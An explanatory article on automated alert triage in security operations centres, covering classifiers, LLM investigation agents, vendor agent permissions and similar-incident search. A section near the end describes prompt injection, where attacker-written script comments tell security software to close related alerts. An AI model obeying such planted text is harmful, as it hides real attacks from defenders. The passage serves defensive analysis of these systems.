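1. Each alert becomes a row with the customer, detection rule, product, category and severity, plus 67 numerical inputs that security researchers helped design.
2. Each customer, rule and other category value gets its own column. Customers and rules with fewer than 10 alerts share a generic value.
3. The system adds up the rows of all alerts in an incident. It keeps at most 1,000 incidents for any one combination of detection rules and verdict, which limits how far a noisy rule can dominate the training.
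4. Principal component analysis, a method that replaces many columns with a few weighted combinations of them, reduces tens of thousands of columns to about 40 while keeping 95% of the variation.

The model is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The customer is one of the inputs, so the model can learn the habits of a particular SOC.

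An incident needs a single label for training, but analysts sometimes give it several. Microsoft uses the majority label and resolves ties in favour of "real attack". If analysts graded a sign-in harmless and a script malicious, the incident would count as an attack, but a second sign-in graded harmless would change its label to harmless. The rule is reasonable for noisy labels, but it could train the model to classify an incident as harmless when it contains a small sign of an attack among routine alerts.

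### What 41% recall means

Across 12 regions, the triage model averaged 87% precision and 86% recall, with each of the three verdicts counting equally. The paper's introduction gives the same precision but a recall of 41%, which is the share of incidents for which the live product shows a verdict and would be better called "coverage". Microsoft shows a verdict only if the model is confident enough for about 90% of its recommendations to be correct.

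For every 100 incidents, an analyst sees about 41 recommended verdicts, of which roughly four are wrong. The analyst has to investigate the other 59 incidents without a recommendation. The model has not classified those 59 as harmless, so they aren't missed attacks, but a missing verdict is not a sign that an incident is harmless.

The test results for one region show which errors the model makes when it must give every incident a verdict:

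| Analysts' verdict | Model: real attack | Model: real but harmless | Model: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Real but harmless | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False alarm | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

In the Guided Response paper, the model classified 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as harmless. The paper describes these errors as rare, at 2.4%, which is 220 divided by all 9,160 incidents. The product's confidence threshold should remove some of these errors, but the paper doesn't report how many.

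About 81% of the remaining errors involve the middle verdict, "real but harmless". It has no standard definition, so SOCs, and analysts within the same SOC, use it differently. One analyst could call the repaired laptop from the payroll example "real but harmless" while another calls it a "false alarm", and no model can match both.

Microsoft doesn't use these verdicts to close incidents. Its researchers argue that full automation is often impractical because it needs very high confidence, such as 99%. Customers confirmed 89% of the recommendations they responded to and dismissed the rest. This is encouraging, although an analyst can confirm a verdict without checking it.

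### The GUIDE dataset

Microsoft released GUIDE, a dataset from the same region, and later added priority labels to it. GUIDE covers two weeks at about 6,100 organisations and contains 1 million incidents labelled with customers' verdicts, 1.6 million alerts and 13 million pieces of evidence, such as files and addresses. Another 26,000 labels record response actions. Researchers train models on 70% of the data and test them on the rest.

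The recommended score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, where F1 is *2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*. Attacks count for a third of the score however few there are, so a model can't get a good macro-F1 by doing well only on harmless incidents.

GUIDE lets researchers compare methods on real incidents, which is rare in this field. But the answers it treats as correct are analysts' verdicts, which reflect their disagreements, and its two weeks of data are too short to test a model that relies on a month of history. Microsoft also replaced names with random identifiers and added noise to the timestamps to protect customers, so researchers can't check whether a verdict was right.

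### Guided Response since 2024

According to Microsoft's documentation, the product still recommends one of three verdicts, and administrators can now upload their organisation's own guidelines to shape the recommendations. *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response* (Zeevi, 2025) announced a larger change. Recommendations now draw on TITAN, a graph of addresses, files, email senders and other entities. If one entity is known to be malicious, TITAN treats its neighbours as suspect. Incidents containing an entity flagged by TITAN now get a recommendation, including some that previously had none. Zeevi writes that precision improved in early testing but gives no numbers, so the 2024 results describe the launch version and may not apply to today's.

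Microsoft's application card for Copilot in Defender tells customers to have a qualified analyst review classifications before acting on them. The card also lists an autonomous alert-triage agent, which can make the decision that Guided Response leaves to the analyst. According to Microsoft, it began as a phishing agent that closes false alarms itself, and a preview version now covers some identity and cloud alerts.

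### Why wrong closures stay hidden

In the example with 10,000 alerts, analysts open all 495 wrongly escalated alerts and complain about the model, but no one opens the five attacks it closed. Whoever tunes the model is likely to respond to the complaints by moving the threshold so that the model closes more alerts.

An analyst who rereads 100 of the 9,410 closed alerts, chosen at random, has about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five attacks among them. For a 95% chance, the analyst would need to reread more than 4,200, which defeats the purpose of closing them. Several weeks of these spot checks give a useful estimate of the error rate but still miss most of the attacks.

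Microsoft states that AI classification removed half the noise from the queue of its Defender Experts service "with 100% accuracy". Without thorough checks for mistakes among the alerts that analysts no longer saw, that figure is little evidence of accuracy.

### AACT at Sophos

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closed alerts in a working SOC and checked for mistakes. The SOC belongs to Sophos, whose analysts monitor many customers' networks. When they consider an alert a real threat, they add it to an investigation and notify the customer. AACT predicts the probability that they will do this and, if it is low enough, closes the alert before an analyst sees it.

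AACT's main inputs are past decisions on similar alerts. It divides the number of alerts that analysts investigated by the number they resolved, over the last 1, 7 and 30 days. It does this for the alert type at one customer, for the alert type across all customers, and for each user, device or other entity in the alert. It also calculates how often analysts labelled such alerts malicious and how long ago the alert type last appeared.

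Suppose analysts resolved 40 new-country sign-in alerts at the payroll employee's company in the last month and investigated two of them. The 30-day rate for that alert type is 5%, which favors closing the alert. But if they investigated the only other alert on her account yesterday, the account's one-day rate is 100%. AACT uses the highest rate among the entities in an alert, so her account alone can raise the score. The rates reflect analysts' decisions within five minutes, so the model can respond to a new attack without retraining.

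When there are no past decisions to count, AACT sets the rate to 0, the same value it gives an alert type that analysts always dismiss. It therefore has to use other inputs, such as how recently the type last appeared, to distinguish unknown alert types from harmless ones.

Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT, which uses gradient boosting, on 474,034 alerts from six months, always training on older alerts and testing on newer ones. They warn that a random split leaks future attack trends into training and inflates the results. Microsoft's split for Guided Response preserved the mix of verdicts but not the order in time, so its results may be somewhat inflated. At a threshold of 0.5, AACT had a precision of 79% and a recall of 78%. A much more cautious threshold for closing alerts would remove 34% of them and miss 1.5% of those that analysts investigated.

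A simple rule based only on the share of each alert type that was malicious did surprisingly well compared with AACT. On a public dataset from simulated networks, the rule missed 12.4% of the malicious alerts and AACT missed 9.0%, with both removing the same number of alerts. Turcotte and colleagues attribute the rule's performance to the simulated alerts being less varied and less noisy than real ones. AACT also did better than a similar rule on Sophos's own data.

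In the same test, DeepCase, an earlier system that groups sequences of alerts, had a recall of 67% when alerts it gave "no opinion" on counted as misses and 93% when they were left out. AACT's recall was 91%. In a SOC, these unjudged alerts go to an analyst, so counting them as missed attacks is harsh on DeepCase, but leaving them out ignores the work they create.

### What AACT missed

In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, with every alert type equally represented. Sophos also uses the analysts' decisions on this sample as new training data, and excludes the alerts that AACT closed. Otherwise, the model could stop passing an alert type to analysts and then be trained on its own closures as if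 they showed that the type was harmless.

Turcotte and colleagues translate the 1.36% into less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. Analysts investigated about 13% of the alerts in the six-month dataset. If the same share applied to all 3.1 million alerts, AACT wrongly closed between 5,000 and 6,000 across all customers.

In all but two of these cases, the same security event set off other alerts that AACT correctly passed on to analysts. For example, if AACT had closed the payroll sign-in but escalated the script, analysts would still have found the intruder. This is a strong result, and sampling makes it far more credible than a vendor's unsupported accuracy claim.

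The two cases are still a minimum, because the count misses any attack that neither the sample nor a customer revealed. Turcotte and colleagues also don't give the sample size or a margin of error. The 1.36% measures disagreement with analysts, so if AACT closes a real attack and the analyst who checks it also judges it harmless, the closure counts as correct.

Both of the fully missed events began with analysts mislabeling earlier alerts, and AACT applied those decisions to later ones. Sophos usually corrects such labels before the next training run, often after a customer reports them, but the live rates use them immediately. If an analyst wrongly dismisses the payroll sign-in on Monday, AACT is more likely to close the next alert on that account on Tuesday. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions made by experienced analysts or by several analysts independently.

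## Language-model agents that investigate alerts

AACT is a classifier that scores a fixed set of inputs, so it can close the payroll sign-in alert without checking whether the employee is on holiday. A language-model agent can check this with tools such as a SIEM search or a staff directory lookup. Starting from the alert, it picks a query, reads the result and decides what to look up next. When it has enough evidence, it writes a verdict and lists what supports it.

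An agent chooses each lookup based on what the last one returned, rather than running lookups chosen in advance as a playbook does, so nobody has to write a workflow for every type of alert. It also doesn't need thousands of labelled cases from the SOC's own past. But it is slower and more expensive than a classifier, two runs on the same alert may differ, and one badly chosen query can lead to the wrong verdict.

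### The payroll incident, step by step

Suppose an agent receives the sign-in alert and the script alert together. With invented results, the investigation might go like this:

1. The agent searches the account's sign-ins for the past 90 days. All of them came from the employee's home country, and none used a VPN.
2. Travel could still explain the new country, so the agent checks the leave calendar. She has booked no leave, but the calendar doesn't cover business trips.
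3. The agent searches the SIEM for other events from the foreign address within ten minutes of the sign-in. The search returns nothing.
4. Ten minutes is a narrow window, so the agent widens it to a day. This time it finds failed sign-ins to six other accounts from the same address, which suggests someone trying a common password on many accounts.
5. The agent looks up which program started the script on the laptop. It was a spreadsheet from an email attachment, not the IT department's deployment tool.
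6. The agent gives the verdict "real attack", cites these results and recommends isolating the laptop and disabling the account.

At step 3, an agent could easily have mistaken the empty search result for evidence that the sign-in was harmless and ended the investigation there.

### Five approaches on the same alerts

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a public dataset through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Each approach received one alert at a time and had to search the surrounding logs itself, with the correct answer hidden. All five used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools:

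- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three lookups and gives its verdict in a single pass.
- **ReAct** makes up to five lookups and chooses each one after reading the previous result.
- **Self-Consistency** runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- **Chain-of-Verification** investigates, then writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and revises.

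Direct-Prompt, the simplest, had the best F1 score, 0.744, but dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. Chain-of-Verification had the worst F1 score, 0.371, and dismissed 70.2% of them. It also used more than six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt. Tokens are the units of text that providers use to bill for a model's use.

The model was capable of catching most of the attacks that individual approaches missed. All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one caught each of the other 199. Whether an agent caught an attack therefore depended largely on how it investigated.

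### Why the agents dismissed attacks

The clearest sign that an agent would wrongly dismiss an attack was that its searches had returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing, perhaps because it covered the wrong hour or machine. None of the five approaches had a step to check whether the agent had searched enough before it closed the alert.

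Further searching often made this worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The habit of dismissing alerts after empty searches is hard to notice in a queue of mostly harmless alerts, because the dismissal is usually correct. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, about a third of all 602 misses. In the other 391, the agent found records and still reached the wrong verdict.

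Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, mostly by turning correct dismissals into false alarms. In 74 of those 95 cases, it had only reread the same evidence along with its own earlier reasoning. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

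The agents also put no more effort into closing alerts than into escalating them. Four of the five made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating it. An analyst should search more before closing an alert, because wrongly closed alerts tend to stay hidden.

### What AIDA changes

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to prevent these failures. It divides the work among four components, which write to a shared record that none of them can erase:

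- The **Strategist** chooses the searches, at most five in a round, and then commits to a verdict that cites specific evidence.
- The **Executor**, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches. It records an empty search differently from one that failed.
- The **Adversary** sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
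- The **Judge** makes the final decision or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. In the payroll incident, the empty search at step 3 would count as a gap in the evidence and not support a dismissal.

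On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It averaged 4.8 lookups before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. An alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, compared with less than two cents for Direct-Prompt. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day instead of $160.

The most distinctive part of the design is that the Adversary challenges the Strategist's verdict and the Judge then decides. This review reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, but it doesn't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. All 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned were escalations of harmless alerts, so the Strategist had already escalated all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round.

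A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist working alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, as many as the full protocol, while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Removing only the Adversary left the F1 score almost unchanged and more than halved the token use.

The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the improvement over Direct-Prompt. They tell it that dismissal is the higher-stakes decision and that, for scanning attacks, a lack of related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless. They also tell it to favour escalation when the alert itself contains traces of an attacker's tools. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario. They didn't give Direct-Prompt the same advice, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap at a fraction of the cost.

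### An easy set of attacks

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Software that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all others would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, giving it an F1 score of 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958.

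A SOC couldn't rely on this rule, because broken links cause the same web-server errors and the rule works only for someone who has seen the answers. But the comparison shows that the sample barely tests the judgement needed for the payroll incident. The sample's 433 alerts for successful mail logins were all harmless, so no agent had to distinguish a stolen account from a travelling employee. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that didn't involve web scanning.

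In a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts among 337 and raised two false alarms. Twenty is a small sample, and Tsegai and colleagues don't break it down by type of attack. AIDA missed one attack alert because its search was incomplete. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a scan and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal.

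GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models, so 40.4% is a poor estimate of what a simple agent would miss today. The study didn't test the five basic approaches on any newer model, but it did test AIDA on five open-weight models, which a SOC can host itself. On the 300-alert test, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 score of 0.952, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size, scored 0.098. A good protocol evidently can't compensate for an unsuitable model, and size doesn't reliably predict which models are suitable.

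### SIR-Bench and its human comparison

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and tested one of its agents on a wider range of attacks in *SIR-Bench*. They took 129 patterns from real incidents and replayed variations of them in controlled cloud accounts. This produced 794 cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms.

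Begimher and colleagues compare this with human analysts, who they say detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these figures to "SOC operational data" but give no citation, sample size or description of the cases. Security engineers wrote the benchmark's correct answers, but the paper reports no test in which analysts investigated the same 794 cases under the same conditions. The comparison therefore can't show that the agent outperforms people.

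The figures for the agent are also inconsistent. The rejection rates for the four attack categories, weighted by number of cases, average about 69%, not the reported 73.4%. The agent also reportedly made at least five new findings in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible because any case with at least five findings also has at least three.

False alarms make up only about 40% of the benchmark's cases. In a queue where 100 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, an agent with these error rates would escalate 97 of the attacks and more than 2,600 harmless alerts.

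The benchmark's best idea is to measure "novel findings", which must be absent from the original alert, so an agent gets no credit for rewording it. The agent found 41.9% of the novel findings the engineers expected. That figure may be too high, because none of the four categories scored above it and three scored below. An agent can therefore be right that the payroll account is compromised and still miss a second account that the intruder created. If the analyst contains only what the agent reported, the intruder can get back in through the second account.

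Its evidence came only from CloudTrail, the AWS record of activity in a cloud account, which doesn't show programs running on a machine. The agent rejected only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files. CloudTrail wouldn't show the script running on the payroll laptop either.

### Dividing the work by type of alert

In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), one agent manages the process and another sends the alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as those for unusual cloud sign-ins or command-line activity. Each workflow has its own agent that gathers evidence, and a final agent combines the results in a report. If any workflow calls for escalation, the alert goes to an analyst. The payroll incident would go to the sign-in and command-line agents.

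For alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds, while the single agent took 45, and it used nearly six times as many tokens. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but don't report it, so readers can't tell how many attacks CORTEX missed.

### What Palo Alto's agents may do

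Palo Alto Networks offers agents in Cortex XSIAM and in Cortex AgentiX, the successor to XSOAR. An analyst makes a request in a chat window, and the agent plans and carries out a series of actions. The company's *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* lists specialised agents for email, endpoints, networks and other areas. Several can contain threats as well as investigate them, but an agent can only take actions that the user running it has permission to take.

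Whether an action needs a person's approval depends on its label in the customer's system. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions*, the product has more than 50 built-in actions, and those that change real systems are labelled "sensitive" by default. Isolating a device or revoking a user's access therefore waits for approval, while a lookup runs immediately. Customers can remove the label from a built-in action, and they choose the label for any action they add. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* says that sensitive actions "never run automatically", but an action loses this protection if someone removes its "sensitive" label.

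An agent can also start without a request from an analyst. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Response (Preview)* describes automation rules that start an agent when a matching issue appears. The feature is off by default, and customers must request access. The agent works alone until it reaches a sensitive action, then pauses and creates a task for someone to approve or decline.

The company's similarly named "autonomous playbooks" are a separate feature. Palo Alto Networks writes and updates these workflows itself and, according to its *Autonomous playbooks*, switches them on in new customer environments from 31 May 2026.

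### What Splunk's agent may do

Splunk's equivalent is the AI SOC analyst, an agent in the cloud version of Enterprise Security. It investigates a finding before a human analyst opens it, then suggests a verdict of true positive, false positive, benign positive or "needs review". Customers need the Premier edition, version 8.7 or later, with Splunk SOAR connected, and must ask a Splunk representative to turn the agent on.

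Splunk limits the agent to about 200 findings per customer each day, so a large SOC still needs another way to handle most of its queue. If a detection produces more than 10 findings at once, the agent examines only the first 10, so attacker activity in the rest gets no AI analysis.

Administrators can also let the agent open an investigation when it classifies a finding as a true positive, and close a finding when it classifies the activity as harmless. This is hard to reconcile with Splunk's assurance that the agent "never changes any fields on your behalf". The assurance may refer only to the analyst's verdict, which the agent doesn't overwrite.

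Splunk (2026) describes an agent that runs permitted response actions itself and recommends the others to an analyst. For actions through Splunk SOAR, customers can choose "Automatic run" or "Approval required". The setup instructions don't specify the default, so an administrator should check the setting for every action before turning the agent on.

Requests typed into the chat have their own safeguards, which seem uneven. In Splunk's examples, the agent asks for double confirmation before it disables a user, but the examples don't mention confirmation before it blocks an address. Splunk also adds any SOAR connector a customer installs to the agent's preselected list, so connecting a new firewall could give the agent tools that nobody meant it to have.

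### Text that an attacker wrote

An agent has to read text that may come from the attacker. The attacker can choose file names, script comments, email subjects and the text a browser sends to identify itself. All of these can end up in an alert or in the logs the agent searches.

This is a risk because a language model receives instructions and evidence as text in the same input and can't reliably tell them apart. The script on the payroll laptop might contain a comment claiming that IT approved the script and that security software should close any related alert. A person would find such a comment very suspicious, but a model might follow it as an instruction or accept it as evidence that the script is harmless. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A classifier that reads only counts and categories isn't exposed to it, although attackers can fool classifiers in other ways.

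According to AIDA's instructions, an alert's contents are often the only signal of an attack in a scan, so removing the text would also remove the evidence. A second agent also offers limited protection, since AIDA's Adversary and Judge read the same planted comment as the Strategist.

Palo Alto Networks documents four general protections. An agent can use only its assigned actions, it has no more permissions than its user, sensitive actions need approval, and an audit log records what the agent did. These measures limit the damage if text planted by an attacker persuades an agent to disable an account. They do much less if the text persuades the agent that malicious activity is harmless, because that verdict may never require approval. The company's security page doesn't mention text written by attackers.

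*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names prompt injection as a risk and recommends human review and automatic checks on a model's output. An automatic check could reject an action that doesn't exist or an address in the wrong format. But if injected instructions led the model to label an attack "harmless", the check would accept the label because it is a valid answer.

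Researchers know about prompt injection but have hardly measured it in these systems. Wei and colleagues list it among CORTEX's limitations, and Begimher and colleagues leave testing it to future work. Tsegai and colleagues warn that an attacker could influence the evidence, and recommend access controls and human review for high-impact decisions. None of the three papers reports how often planted text changed a verdict.

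## Finding similar past incidents

An analyst who opens the payroll incident will want to know whether the team has seen anything like it before. Last summer's case of an employee signing in while on holiday might explain the foreign sign-in, and an old break-in might show what an intruder did next. Searching past cases by hand is slow, and a new analyst won't know what to look for.

Cortex XSOAR automates the search with a script called DBotFindSimilarIncidents. Palo Alto Networks calls it a machine learning model, but customers don't have to train it. An analyst can run it from an open incident, or a playbook can run it as a step. Palo Alto Networks' *Additional Machine Learning Scripts*, written for version 6.14, describes the process:

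1. The script limits the candidates by date, by number, or to incidents with identical values in certain fields, such as the incident type.
2. It compares the fields that the customer chose and gives each one a similarity score.
3. If the customer wants, it also looks for shared indicators, such as network addresses and files.
4. It combines the field scores into one score per incident, drops incidents below a threshold and displays the rest.

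Limiting the candidates saves time, but it excludes incidents outside the limits from the later steps. The script can't find last summer's sign-in if an analyst filed it under a different incident type or if the search goes back only a month.

The script compares text, categorical and JSON fields differently. It gives text fields, such as a command line, partial credit when they partly overlap. Categorical fields, such as a host name, count only if the values are identical. JSON fields hold structured data, such as the list of Cortex XDR alerts in an incident. Palo Alto Networks' *DBotFindSimilarIncidents* gives web addresses as an example of both text and categorical fields. The addresses of two pages on the same phishing site can count as similar only if the script treats them as text.

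### How the text comparison probably works

Palo Alto Networks doesn't name the method that the current script uses for text. The script's predecessor used TF-IDF, according to Palo Alto Networks' *FindSimilarIncidentsByText*, so the current script may well do something similar. Like the formula behind Microsoft's priority score, TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a text and the rarer it is across all texts.

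Software usually compares the two resulting lists of weights by cosine similarity:

*similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)*

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the weights of word *i* in the two texts. The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose two incidents have the descriptions "new country sign-in payroll" and "new country sign-in sales", with "sign-in" counted as one word. If every word has a weight of 1, the similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. If the department names are rarer and have a weight of 3, the similarity falls to 3/12, or 0.25. It falls because the rare words count most, even though an analyst might consider the two sign-ins closely related.

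A related XSOAR script from Palo Alto Networks, which groups incidents into clusters, lets customers choose either words or short runs of characters as the units of text. With runs of characters, two network addresses that differ only in the last digit would look alike.

### Three matches among 1,051 incidents

In Palo Alto Networks' worked example, an analyst searches for incidents similar to one from Splunk. The analyst limits the search to incidents of the same type, which leaves 1,051 candidates, and sets the script to compare seven fields. Five, including the host and the threat group, don't exist in the incidents. The script reports this in its summary and compares the other two, the alert's details and its source addresses.

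Three incidents score above the threshold of 0.5:

| Past incident | Details | Source addresses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.63 | 1 | 0.82 |

The documentation doesn't specify how the script "aggregates" the field scores. The result for incident C is consistent with a plain average, since (1 + 0.63) / 2 is 0.815. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would have given 0.79.

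A score of 1 means only that the incidents matched on the two fields compared. Incidents A and B could still differ from the new one in both host and threat group, which the analyst also wanted to compare.

If the script takes a plain average, the missing fields could have changed the result. If all seven fields had existed and the other five had matched nothing, A and B would have scored 2/7, or 0.29, and the script would have shown no matches. C would have scored 0.95 if the other five had matched perfectly.

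### Choosing the fields

The choice of fields also determines which past case the analyst sees. Suppose the payroll company has two earlier incidents on file. In the first, the same employee signed in from abroad on holiday, and an unrelated printer script raised an alert on her laptop. In the second, an intruder took over a sales account and ran almost the same script as the one on the payroll laptop. With invented field scores and a plain average, the results would be:

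| Fields compared | Holiday incident | Sales break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 0 |
| Description | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Command line | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Average of account and description** | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **Average of description and command line** | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| **Average of all three** | 0.63 | 0.57 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.5, an analyst who compares accounts and descriptions sees only the harmless holiday incident, while one who compares descriptions and command lines sees only the break-in. Comparing all three fields returns both incidents, with the holiday incident ranked first.

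Customers can let the script use a predefined set of fields, although Palo Alto Networks notes that choosing them by hand could give more accurate results. The most useful fields also vary by incident, such as the account for a suspicious sign-in or the sender and link for a phishing email, so a SOC could set them separately in each playbook.

### Shared indicators

Two incidents can have little text in common and still involve the same attacker. If the script finds that the payroll sign-in and an old malware alert share a network address, that link may be more useful than any similarity in wording.

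Palo Alto Networks' *DBotFindSimilarIncidentsByIndicators* script gives each past incident a score between 0 and 1, based on how many indicators it shares with the current incident and how rare they are. Rarer indicators add more to the score. An address that has appeared in only two incidents is strong evidence of a link, whereas an organization's own VPN address has probably appeared in thousands. The script ignores indicators that have appeared in more than a set number of incidents. Palo Alto Networks doesn't publish the scoring formula.

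The limit could also remove useful evidence. If 300 employees report the same phishing email, its malicious link appears in 300 incidents and may exceed the limit because the attack is large. Customers can raise the limit, but more incidents will then match because they share ordinary company addresses.

### Matching in Copilot Guided Response

According to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response compares each new incident with up to 180 days of earlier incidents from the same organisation, without the customer having to choose fields. A separate process builds up this history by working backwards one day at a time.

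The system represents each incident as an embedding and a hash. The embedding is a list of about 40 numbers, the same principal components that the verdict model uses. The hash is a short code computed from the sorted list of detection rules in the incident. The payroll incident would have the same hash as every other incident at the company that combined the new-country rule with the script rule, whatever the account, country or script.

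The system then looks for matches in this order:

1. It takes past incidents with the same hash and the same verdict as the one its model recommends for the new incident.
2. If it has fewer than five, it adds incidents with the same hash but a different verdict.
3. If it still has fewer than five, it adds incidents whose embeddings are close to the new one by cosine similarity.
4. It shows at most five, with exact matches first and the most recent incident first in a tie.

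Cosine similarity depends on the direction of the two lists, not their size, so an incident with ten alerts can closely match one with two alerts of the same kinds. This is useful because an attack in progress keeps producing alerts.

Preferring matching verdicts makes the list of similar incidents seem to support whatever the model recommends. Suppose the company has had 60 incidents with the same two rules as the payroll incident, of which 57 were harmless and three were attacks. From this same history, the analyst sees five harmless incidents if the model predicts "harmless", but the three attacks followed by two harmless incidents if it predicts "real attack".

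An analyst could easily mistake five harmless precedents for independent confirmation of a "harmless" verdict, even though the verdict determined which precedents appeared. The list also doesn't show how common each outcome was, because the system stores at most five incidents for each combination of hash and verdict. The analyst would learn more from the totals, 57 harmless incidents and three attacks, than from the five cases.

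The paper also doesn't make clear whose verdict the system stores with each past incident. It sometimes calls the verdict a "grade", which an analyst gives, and sometimes a "recommendation", which the model gives. If the verdict is the model's, the model would be agreeing with its own earlier recommendations, and that agreement would be worth even less.

### What the 94% measures

Microsoft had no list of correct matches to test against, so it asked its security researchers to judge the suggestions. They took 1,000 random incidents that varied in size, product, organisation and region, and randomly picked one suggested match for each. They judged 94% of these matches relevant and 2% dissimilar, based on criteria such as shared attack patterns and entity types. The paper doesn't describe the remaining 4%.

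With 1,000 incidents, the margin of error from sampling is only about 1.5 percentage points, so most suggestions probably looked relevant to experts. But an exact match has the same detection rules as the new incident by definition, and nearly always shares its attack pattern. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,000 were exact matches, or how well a simple search for the same rules would have done. It also doesn't test whether the matches helped analysts reach the right verdict.

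Suggestions were worse for small organisations, which have little history, and for incidents with hundreds of alerts across many products, which are rare. The second weakness is serious because analysts most need help with these large incidents. Microsoft responded by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Across regions, 98% of incidents get at least one suggestion.

Microsoft's 0.9 isn't comparable with the 0.82 in the XSOAR example because it comes from comparing summaries of the alerts in each incident, while XSOAR's figure combines whichever fields the customer picked. Palo Alto Networks' documentation gives no accuracy figure for its script.

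### The same alert with a different cause

A sign-in from last summer and one from this morning could match on every field the SIEM recorded, including the account, the country and the detection rule, even though the employee made the first and an intruder with her password made the second. The information that distinguishes them is in the leave calendar, which neither system compares.

The most useful part of a past case is the recorded reason for its outcome, because the analyst can check whether that reason applies again. For example, if the old case notes read "on holiday, confirmed with her manager", the analyst knows to call the manager. A match whose notes read only "false positive" adds almost nothing.

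XSOAR customers can display extra fields next to each match without affecting its score. The documentation's example includes the command line, attack technique, severity and several other fields, but not the outcome or closing notes. A SOC that uses the script to support verdicts should add both.

Attackers can also make malicious activity resemble past benign incidents. An intruder who knows that the IT department deploys software with a certain script can copy the script's file name and command line. The malicious run would then match dozens of cases that were correctly closed as benign.

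### Errors inherited from past cases

An analyst might close an intruder's sign-in to the payroll account as harmless, mistaking it for travel. When the intruder signs in again a week later, the search returns the first case with that verdict, and a busy analyst closes the second one too. The search for a third sign-in then returns both cases. After five, the whole list in Guided Response could consist of the first mistake and four others that followed from it.

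Such an error is easier to catch with a similarity search than with a classifier like the one at Sophos, which spreads the error through its statistics. The search shows the analyst the actual past case, but this helps only if the analyst opens the case and checks its evidence.

Even careful analysts don't all use the label "real but harmless" in the same way, so the verdict on a similar past case may reflect which analyst was on shift. If analysts recorded when they had relied on an earlier case, a later reader could tell whether five matching verdicts came from five separate investigations or from one investigation whose verdict was repeated four times.

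### Attacks with no precedent

A similarity search returns the closest past incidents it can find, but none of them may resemble a new kind of attack. A similarity threshold can remove poor matches, but it doesn't help when a new attack triggers familiar rules, because the alert then looks like earlier ones. For example, if an intruder uses an unknown flaw to steal a session and then signs in from abroad, the new-country rule fires as usual, and the search shows the analyst past incidents caused by employees travelling.

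Guided Response gives at least one suggestion for 98% of incidents, but some of those incidents may have no real precedent. It also covers only activity that an existing detection rule has flagged, so an attack that triggers no rule never reaches the search.

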